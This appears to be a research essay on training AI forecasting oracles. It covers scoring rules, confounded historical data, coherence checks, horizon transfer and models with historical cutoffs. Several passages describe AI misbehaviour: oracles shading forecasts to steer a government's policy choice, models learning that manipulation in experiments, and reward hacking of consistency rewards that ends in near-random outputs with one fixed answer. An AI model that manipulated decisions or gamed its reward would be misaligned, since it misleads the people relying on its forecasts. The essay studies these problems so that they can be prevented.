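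The main theorem assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the government picks the best policy and every oracle is honest about it. The oracles have no reason to lie about the rejected policies, but only a weak reason to be accurate about them. If the government also wants accurate forecasts for those, it can randomize among the policies it finds acceptable, without risking a terrible one. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum score works in general. Ordinary accuracy training is therefore unlikely to produce honest policy advice by accident.

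The group method happens to come close to this rule. With eight attempts and no division by the standard deviation, each attempt's advantage is exactly seven-eighths of its zero-sum score. If a developer had each attempt forecast the outcome of every policy, chose a policy using all the forecasts, and scored all eight attempts on the result, they would be using joint scoring. But the attempts differ by chance, so the theorem's assumption of shared knowledge would hold only roughly.

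Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences acted on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the models learn during training how their forecasts affected the decision. With an ordinary accuracy score, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, while their accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better.

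In a second experiment, zero-sum training reduced manipulation that models had already learned. It worked better when the two competing forecasts differed slightly than when training ignored the forecasts' effect on decisions. These results show that the mechanism can work in actual training, but the models were tiny and the test environment included no real policies.

The assumption that the oracles know the same things matters a lot. Suppose a rival knows nothing and says 50% for both policies, and the government averages the two forecasts. An honest oracle gets A tried and scores 0.1² = 0.01. If the oracle instead says 5% for A, the government tries B and the oracle scores 0.4² = 0.16. The oracle again gains by lowering its forecast for A, this time because its rival is more wrong about B.

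Two copies of one model have nearly equal knowledge, but they also share mistakes. If both wrongly believe that A is hopeless, neither has a reason to correct the other. Their combined score is always zero, so they can't raise it by colluding, but they also lose nothing by agreeing on the same false forecasts.

Joint scoring removes only the incentive to influence which policy the government picks. If an oracle could affect a policy's success in some other way, it could gain by making its rival's forecast wrong. The options also have to be specific. If one option is just "raising the minimum wage", the oracle could still influence the amount. Listing every amount would create many options, but Hudson shows that a government can find the best of 1,000 with about ten comparisons by repeatedly asking which half to keep.

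### A forecast given a policy is not the policy's effect

To avoid these incentive problems, a developer could train the oracle on records of past decisions. The oracle can't influence which option anyone tried, so honest forecasts earn the best score. But an honest estimate of how often unemployment was high where governments raised the minimum wage can still be a bad estimate of what raising it would do.

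Suppose the archive covers 200 decisions, half of them made in booms and half in slumps. Governments mostly raised the minimum wage in booms. In both conditions, raising it made high unemployment five percentage points more likely:

| Economy | Raised it | High unemployment after raising | Didn't raise it | High unemployment without raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 80 | 15% | 20 | 10% |
| Slump | 20 | 55% | 80 | 50% |
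| All | 100 | 23% | 100 | 42% |

An oracle that can't tell booms from slumps gets its best Brier score by forecasting 23% if the minimum wage rises and 42% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a government that compared them would conclude that raising the minimum wage prevents unemployment, when it actually causes some. Pandemic forecasts can mislead in the same way, and reciprocal scoring tries to avoid this by asking directly about effects.

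Following the advice doesn't expose the mistake. If every government raised the minimum wage, in booms and slumps alike, unemployment would be high 35% of the time. That is worse than the forecast of 23% but looks better than the 42% in the old records. No government would leave the minimum wage alone, so no new data would reveal that the true figure for doing so is 30%. Even if the developer retrained the oracle every year, it would keep giving the same bad advice.

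Telling the oracle about the state of the economy fixes this example, because the comparison within each row is correct. In general, the records need to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but governments often act on private briefings or political pressures that never reach an archive. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for private evidence in live decisions by having the adviser make a separate recommendation for each thing the decision-maker might know. The adviser still needs to learn what each option would do in each case.

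Random choice removes the oracle's reason to mislead, and it also helps here because it removes the link between a policy and the circumstances in which governments usually choose it. If a coin toss had decided who raised the minimum wage, booms and slumps would be equally common in both groups, and the archive would show 35% against 30%. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes random choice as a way to get an unbiased sample of the possible futures.

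A developer training an oracle to give advice should therefore give the most weight to records of randomized decisions, such as drug trials or job schemes that allocated places by lottery. The oracle can practise on these by pastcasting, and its scores will reflect how well it predicts the effects of decisions. Ordinary records are still useful for learning how economies behave, but a high score on them is weak evidence of good advice. For national policies that nobody has ever randomized, the oracle has to generalize from smaller experiments, and its score on past records can't show whether it has done so correctly.

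## Do coherent forecasts turn out to be accurate?

Coherence is attractive as a substitute for the truth because a developer can measure it immediately, even for a question about 2036. But it is useful only if it is related to accuracy. Three claims about that relationship are easy to confuse: that coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, that repairing incoherent forecasts makes them more accurate, and that rewarding coherence makes a forecaster accurate. The third is the strongest, and it doesn't follow from the other two, because a forecaster rewarded only for coherence could learn to make its answers consistent without learning much about the events it is forecasting.

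### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) ran ten kinds of check on forecasters that used eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some checks are simple, such as asking about an event and its opposite, or asking the same question in different words. Others involve conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, it should give the party a 20% chance of doing both.

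Their main measure of incoherence is a trader's guaranteed profit, as in a Dutch book, except that the imagined market adjusts its prices as the trader buys. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The trader's profit from the fusion answers of 60% and 60% is 0.041. This measure is stricter near certainty than the Dutch-book measure L(p). Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, and answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both totals are ten points away from 100%, so L(p) is 0.05 for both pairs, but the trader makes 0.010 from the first pair and 0.057 from the second.

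Paleka and colleagues then compared incoherence with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. A positive correlation means that the less coherent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability, as in the tax example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
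| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |

A second measure, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But the news test included only 12 forecasters, so a correlation of 0.49 could easily be luck. Better models may also just be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the table. The conditional-probability result is more convincing because the correlation was strong on both sets of questions.

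### How incoherent are current models?

The stock-return experiments by Andrews and Sarkar covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by coherence and by Brier score gave similar results, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but coherence separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, compared with 32 for Brier scores.

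However, the most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, rather than a newer frontier model. The task may explain this. Each model saw 60 past returns and estimated the chance that the next one would fall in a given range. A model that counts past returns the same way every time will be coherent and reasonably accurate, but counting past returns isn't much like forecasting an election.

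Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. As described earlier, irrelevant remarks, even a mention of that morning's coffee, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Relevant information could too. The model's answers were less coherent when it was told the company's name, and much less coherent when it was also given a news headline about the company. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that their ranking of the models would hold with a different prompt, so a developer shouldn't rely too much on one coherence score.

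### Common sense instead of logic

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern among nine research agents that each answered the same 1,430 resolved questions. FutureSearch argues that strict logical checks catch only very bad forecasters, because frontier agents rarely fail them outright. The stock experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, but their models used only the information in the prompt, while FutureSearch's agents read dozens of pages per question.

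FutureSearch looks for a looser kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia will invade Austria. These forecasts break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is an almost 90% chance it will invade Austria, which is absurd. A reviewing model checks an agent's forecasts for problems like this and repairs them, in this case by raising the 8% a little and cutting the 7% a lot. FutureSearch measures an agent's inconsistency as the average number of percentage points by which the reviewing model moves its forecasts.

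The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the least repair, at 0.96 points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, at 2.04 points. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between needing less repair and being more accurate was 0.85. The repair measure, which doesn't use outcomes, separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while Brier scores separated 22.

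This is useful to a developer choosing between agents, but the measure may not capture consistency. A reviewer who calls 7% absurd for Austria is making a forecast about Austria. The measure therefore partly reflects how far each agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's own, and a good reviewer will disagree less with good forecasters. FutureSearch could test this by showing the reviewer each forecast alone. If the reviewer still moved the same agents' forecasts the most, the measure would be closer to a proxy label than to a test of coherence.

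A leak could also produce the correlation, because a model that has memorized the outcomes will be accurate and perfectly coherent. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch tested the model for leaks and found none, but still treats the result as provisional.

### A floor under the error

There is a mathematical reason for incoherent forecasters to be inaccurate. The true chances of a set of events are always coherent, and L(p) is the distance from the oracle's answers to the nearest coherent set. The truth can't be closer than that, so

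largest error in any single answer ≥ L(p)

Mistral Small 3.2's average of 0.20 means that, for a typical stock, at least one of its 14 answers was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives a minimum of only 0.2 points, so we learn almost nothing about its accuracy. Strict coherence can therefore reveal a bad forecaster, but it provides less information as forecasters improve, and it never sets an upper limit on their error.

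### Does repair help?

Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set always has a better total Brier score. The gain may be small, though.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster to exploit this idea. For each question, it also asked GPT-4o-mini a related one, such as its opposite. It treated the answers as market prices, calculated where a profit-seeking trader would move them, and reported the adjusted answer to the original question. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

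Yuan and colleagues compared several kinds of repair on GPT-5.1's forecasts, along with versions of their own trained model that lacked one ingredient. The inconsistency column covers groups of answers that should add up to 100%:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
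| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Full trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model without GPT-5.1's explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |

The methods that removed all inconsistency were less accurate than asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers. When GPT-5.1 repaired its own forecasts, they became perfectly coherent but less accurate.

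Incoherence is a sign of error, but it doesn't reveal which answer to change. GPT-5.1 forecast the same events less accurately when the questions were reversed, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original questions. Making the two answers coherent by moving both the same amount pulls the better forecast towards the worse one. When the trained model didn't have GPT-5.1's explanations to help it choose which answer to change, it removed nearly as much inconsistency but lost most of its gain in accuracy.

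FutureSearch's reviewer also used judgement to decide which forecasts to move. Its repairs improved the average Brier score of each of the nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The least consistent agents generally gained the most, while Opus 5 gained almost nothing. A gain of 0.003 is small, but it is about the gap between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. The best agents will have to know more about the world to improve further.

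### What happens when training rewards consistency

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether rewarding consistency makes forecasts more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues removed the consistency penalty, the model's accuracy didn't get worse. The difference between −9.3% and −9.7% could easily be due to chance. The penalty made the forecasts more consistent, which is useful if people need to act on several together, but the gain in accuracy came from the other parts of the training.

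That model also learned from outcomes, so it doesn't show what would happen without them. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have rewarded models for giving consistent answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 32 times. Every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a point, whether or not that answer was right.

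At first this worked well. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy also rose quickly but peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Training for longer on one of the other sets caused a similar collapse.

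The early success doesn't require the model to learn any new mathematics. Suppose 60% of its attempts are right on seven problems out of ten, 40% are right on the other three, and its wrong attempts at a problem all give the same answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. With enough attempts, the most common answer is right on the seven problems and wrong on the three, so training every attempt to match it raises accuracy to 70%. But on the three harder problems, accuracy falls from 40% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes a model towards the answer it already gives most often, right or wrong.

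Even after that, a model that hasn't yet reached full agreement can earn more reward by giving the same answer to every question, which is easier than solving the problems. Accuracy doesn't always collapse, though. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose quickly to its limit, and accuracy then levelled off.

The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that rewards of this kind helped Qwen models on mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered well, but did not help Llama models, which had less preparation. This is discouraging for ten-year forecasts, because earlier training cannot cover events that have not happened yet.

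Developers have some ways to prevent a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduces it by taking the reward from a second view of the data, so that the model isn't rewarded just for agreeing with its own current answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the danger depends on whether the errors in a batch of votes share a component. If they don't, they can largely cancel out. The simplest protection is to stop training when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers begins to fall, as Shafayat and colleagues suggest. A developer could do this with short-range forecasts, but would have no known answers to reveal a collapse on the ten-year ones.

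### Accuracy brings coherence

Training on outcomes, by contrast, can make a model more coherent even when coherence isn't rewarded. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on long-range questions that Paleka and colleagues had written, with resolution dates up to 2028. Training reduced the trader's average profit by 15%. The profit fell by 75% on questions about two events both happening, but rose by 46% on questions about an event and its opposite, where the model became less coherent.

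*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained a model to answer questions and report its confidence, with a Brier penalty on the confidence. On questions like those in training, the model's confidence in competing answers added up to nearly 100%, as it should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the total was too high, but closer to 100% than for a model trained only to answer correctly.

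The lower bound on the error helps to explain these results. If every answer is within two percentage points of the truth, L(p) can't exceed 0.02. A forecaster that gets close enough to the truth therefore has to become coherent, but it can become coherent without getting any closer to the truth. This may be much of the reason why coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, in which case rewarding coherence directly would target an effect of accuracy rather than a cause of it.

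### Is a coherent mistake hard to make?

FutureSearch argues that individually reasonable forecasts can be coherent but wrong only if their errors all fit together into a story about a different world. Producing such a story takes effort, so an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone is unlikely to do it by accident.

That seems right for unrelated errors, such as a careless guess about Austria, but less convincing for errors with a common cause. Suppose an oracle wrongly believes that a new reactor design takes five years to build instead of fifteen. Its forecasts of fusion electricity, uranium prices and carbon emissions could all reasonably follow from that belief. They would then be coherent but wrong, all because of one mistake.

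Rewarding coherence weakens the reply further, because training selects for answers that pass the checks, and the easiest ones to find don't require a story. An oracle that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues. The three it fails include both of the checks that multiply conditional probabilities, which were among the best guides to accuracy. Adding those checks to the reward would rule out this shortcut, but an oracle that is certain nothing will ever change passes all ten. FutureSearch recognizes that answering 50% to everything would be consistent and useless, and relies on its agents' forecasts being individually reasonable. That is a fair assumption about agents not trained on the measure, but such training could make it false.

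Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to exploit a consistency reward, and suggest having an adversary invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. A developer could also keep some kinds of check out of training. If consistency improved only on the checks that earned reward, as it did for their trader-based forecaster, the developer would know that the model had learned to pass those checks without understanding the world better. New checks still wouldn't catch the mistaken belief about reactors, because the forecasts that follow from it are consistent with each other.

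Selection can have the same effect more slowly. FutureSearch is adding its consistency measure to its regular evaluations and suggests using it to decide which agents to trust on long-range questions. If a developer keeps whichever version scores best, the measure becomes a reward even though no training run uses it. On questions that resolve within weeks, the developer can check whether the most consistent versions are still the most accurate.

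## Does skill on short questions carry over to long ones?

An oracle trained on outcomes is typically trained on questions that resolve within about three months. A ten-year question takes forty times as long to resolve, so the developer has to hope that the oracle's skill carries over. A developer who uses market prices or expert estimates as labels has the same problem, because the traders' and experts' track records also come mostly from short questions.

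Skill could fail to carry over in two ways. The oracle may lack the ability, because ten-year questions depend on things that hardly matter over three months. Or it may have the ability but not use it, like Arun's imagined model, which had been rewarded for long-range answers that looked right.

Rare breaks in trends are one reason why skill on short questions might not carry over to long ones. Suppose a trend has a 1% chance of breaking in any month. A forecaster who is always certain that the trend will continue is wrong on 3% of three-month questions and 70% of ten-year ones. Compared with forecasting the true probability, this certainty adds 0.49 to the expected Brier loss on the ten-year questions but less than 0.001 on the three-month ones, so training on the three-month questions would barely discourage it.

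Slow trends can make some long-range questions easier. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. But an oracle gets little practice at forecasting slow trends from three-month questions, because population hardly changes in three months.

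### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked two groups, of 13 and 34 people, for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last ones came due in 2022. Some questions asked whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test. The others, which only the 1997 group answered, covered 40 possible border changes and secessions.

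These are the Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the change happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
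| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People still had some skill at 25 years, but how much depended on the topic. The nuclear experts' error was half the base-rate forecaster's. On borders, everyone's error was a third below the base-rate forecaster's at five years but only about an eighth below at 25.

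Tetlock and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster on the topic where expertise gave no advantage at shorter range. If that holds generally, a developer could use short-range results to decide which experts to trust for long-range labels. But the finding rests on only two topics. Only three countries on the nuclear list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the experts' advantage partly reflects three correct forecasts. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance, which they admit biased the test in the forecasters' favor.

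It might seem that a forecaster who is good at five years could reach 25 by arithmetic. If the chance of a change is f in each period, the chance of at least one change in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a 10% risk every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it by less than this formula requires, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they stayed too close to their first number. But the borders didn't follow the formula either. Changes had happened on 10% of the questions after five years and on 23% after 25, well short of 41%. One possible reason is that the risk was concentrated in a few unstable places, some of which changed early. An oracle that extended its short-range forecasts by formula would have overestimated the number of changes.

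The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The proliferation experts gave this a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% from the others, and scored better because it didn't happen. But a single rare event can reverse a ranking of forecasters over ten years. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group did better over ten years doesn't help us choose between their longer forecasts.

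The most useful result for a developer who wants labels may be that averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. Much of the forecasters' disagreement at that range was probably noise, which averaging reduces.

### Forecasting websites and a tournament

Forecasting websites have far more data, but little of it is long-range. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, of which only 1,369 looked more than five years ahead. Surprisingly, the long-range predictions had better Brier scores:

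| Time to resolution | Brier score | Score expected if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 |

This is probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future, such as whether something improbable would happen, and not because the distant future is easier to predict. On any one question, forecasts tend to get better as the resolution date approaches. The last column shows that people were more confident on the longer questions, and the gap between the two scores stayed at about 0.023 throughout. So by this measure, these forecasters were about as well calibrated at long range as at short range, but we can't tell how they would have done on equally hard questions.

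People overestimated the chance that things would happen, especially on longer questions. According to straight-line fits posted in the discussion of the data, a forecast of 50% corresponded to a real chance of about 45% on questions of up to a year and 32% on questions of more than five years. A developer could correct expert labels for a bias like this, as long as the experts were answering similar questions.

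More recently, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity in a 2022 tournament. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. On these forecasts of about three years, the superforecasters did no better overall than the experts. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The group median did better than individuals but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

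Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. On one of these questions, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They overestimated progress in clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

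These results weaken the case for getting long-range labels by hiring people with good short-range records. But the four AI questions all depended on the same trend, so the errors on them are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A developer therefore can't get a clearer answer about 2100 just by giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters. Short-range skill may still help at long range, because nobody knows yet whose beliefs about 2100 are right.

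### AI forecasters at different horizons

Most evidence on AI comes from questions that resolve within hours to months. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that both language models and betting markets became more accurate as an event approached, but some models beat the market when the event was further away. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar pattern with ten models and 150 markets, which had a median length of 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 17% lower than the market's just after trading opened and 83% higher just before it closed.

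The comparison is with the market, which is often thinly traded at first, but whose prices later reflect news faster than the models' forecasts do. An AI system can therefore become less accurate relative to the market even while its forecasts improve, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is better at long-range forecasting.

ForecastBench will eventually provide better evidence, because its organizers collect forecasts on some questions at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. The 10-year forecasts made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034.

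No one appears to have trained a model on short questions and then measured its accuracy on much longer ones. Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules on questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and the tests of OpenForecaster on questions up to 2028 measured only coherence. Paleka and colleagues say there is little evidence that doing well on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. A developer could test this on a small scale now by training a model only on questions shorter than a month and measuring how much of the accuracy gain remains on questions that take three, six and eleven months. If the gain shrank steadily as the questions got longer, it would be unwise to count on it at ten years.

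### When growth breaks

The most worrying evidence comes from Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They asked about 30 models to forecast quantities that were growing, some of which later collapsed. They then checked whether models that do better on general AI benchmarks also forecast better. A positive correlation means that they do:

| Series | How far ahead | Correlation |
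|---|---|---|
| Strategy game with simulated empires | Shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game with simulated empires | Longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| House prices from the end of 2005 | 3 years | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 1 to 4 years | −0.59 |

More capable models made better short-range forecasts but worse long-range ones. They detected accelerating growth and projected it further, so their high-end estimates were far too high when the growth stopped. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 in a simulated epidemic, but +0.61 in a simulation with steady growth and a similar crash. The problem therefore seems to occur only when growth accelerates and then stops.

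Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. Merrill and colleagues used a score that adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose two models each give a 10% chance that measles cases will exceed 10,000, and they don't. Both models get a Brier penalty of 0.01. If the first model puts that 10% at 20,000 cases, thresholds above 10,000 add 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, to its score. If the second puts it at a million cases, those thresholds add 9,900. On the strategy game, the more capable models scored better on yes-or-no forecasts but worse on whole distributions.

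The house-price and hyperinflation tests are less convincing than the others because the researchers picked periods in which the trend was going to break, and any forecaster who extends trends will look bad on those. For measles, they used every season with adequate data, and the pattern still appeared. But the capable models' high measles estimates came closer to the peaks of the severe seasons and hurt accuracy in the ordinary ones, so a hospital planning for a bad year might reasonably prefer those estimates.

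The researchers also usually gave the models only numbers, while a real oracle is told what it is forecasting. When they told the models that the measles series tracked a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series made the correlation positive, though some models may simply have recalled the pandemic from their training data. Context made no difference for hyperinflation.

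Short questions mostly reward extending the trend, so an oracle trained on them could get very good at them while learning a habit that fails on ten-year questions. Developers can reduce this danger by asking for full probability distributions and by including many past episodes in which growth stopped.

### Ability that goes unused

The hyperinflation test also suggests that a model can have relevant information and not use it in a forecast. When asked directly, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. But when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the 1980s, it wrote that inflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)" and then followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

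Training models for something other than forecasting may be part of the cause. Merrill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On epidemics that peaked and declined, this training made the long-range score at least ten times worse on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The comparison shows that a model can become a worse long-range forecaster while its developers train it for something else, but not which part of the training is responsible. It gives no evidence that the models were trying to look right.

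A model that does poorly on long questions may lack the ability to answer them, or it may have the ability and not use it. A developer could try to tell which by briefly training the model on a few hundred of the longest questions available. A large, quick improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability. If it improved only slowly, it probably had to learn something new.

### Testing on decades already past

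A model that has read nothing written since 1930 can forecast the 1940s, and a developer can score its forecasts immediately. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events, so the developer has to train a new model on old text.

Several groups have done so. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of 2,344 historical events for testing its knowledge and whether that knowledge stops at its cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar project in Polish, lists others, including the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT,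 with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

A model family with several cutoffs is especially useful, because the developer can ask about the same event at different horizons. Versions with cutoffs in 2004, 2009 and 2013 could all forecast the same election in 2014. Any fall in accuracy would then come from the longer horizon rather than from different questions, which were the problem with the PredictionBook scores.

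There is little evidence so far on how well these models forecast. Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events and measured how improbable the text was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This roughly measures how quickly talkie's knowledge goes out of date, but it isn't a forecast score, because a sentence about a television broadcast could be improbable for its vocabulary even if talkie would have predicted the event. When people ask talkie for predictions, the results are poor. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 of steamships and railroads.

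Later information leaked even into talkie's training. The model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though its answers treat the war as unlikely. An early version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed. Some old documents in the training data have the wrong date, and others have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to help train talkie as a conversation partner, which can introduce modern ideas too.

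Models with strict cutoffs can help detect leaks in other models. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models whose cutoffs kept them from knowing the answers still ranked a strong year above a weak one up to 64% of the time, because they had general expectations about different periods. Comparing a modern model with random guessing would therefore overstate how much it remembers. Most modern models did better than the models with strict cutoffs, which suggests they remembered the outcomes.

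The other limit is that there isn't much text from before 1931, and most of it comes from imperfect scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current systems.

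Models with later cutoffs can be trained on more and cleaner text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. They still trail ordinary models, but the gap narrows as they get larger. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of such models as a lower bound on what can be predicted without leaks. A weak model's failure to predict ten years ahead therefore wouldn't show that a strong one must fail.

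These models would allow a direct test of whether skill carries over. A developer could train a model with a cutoff at the end of 2013 on questions that resolved within 90 days in early 2014, then ask it about 2024. If its ten-year forecasts improved along with its three-month ones, the skill would have carried over. The developer could also train other copies on market prices or with rewards for coherence, and compare the methods' ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years. No one appears to have done this yet.

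The people who write the test questions know what happened, so they would have to be careful not to give it away. Asking a 2013 model whether a pandemic will close schools around the world by 2021 gives it a strong hint. The developer could reduce this problem by using questions that people wrote at the time.

A harder problem is that history happened only once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster in 2023 could assume that one candidate would win the next American presidential election, make all its other forecasts fit, and have an even chance of looking brilliant. Over a decade, a few wars, recessions and pandemics affect thousands of questions in this way, so a model could get an excellent ten-year score from one or two lucky guesses. Repeating the test with different starting years would help, but the yearly models that begin in 1999 cover only two full decades that don't overlap.
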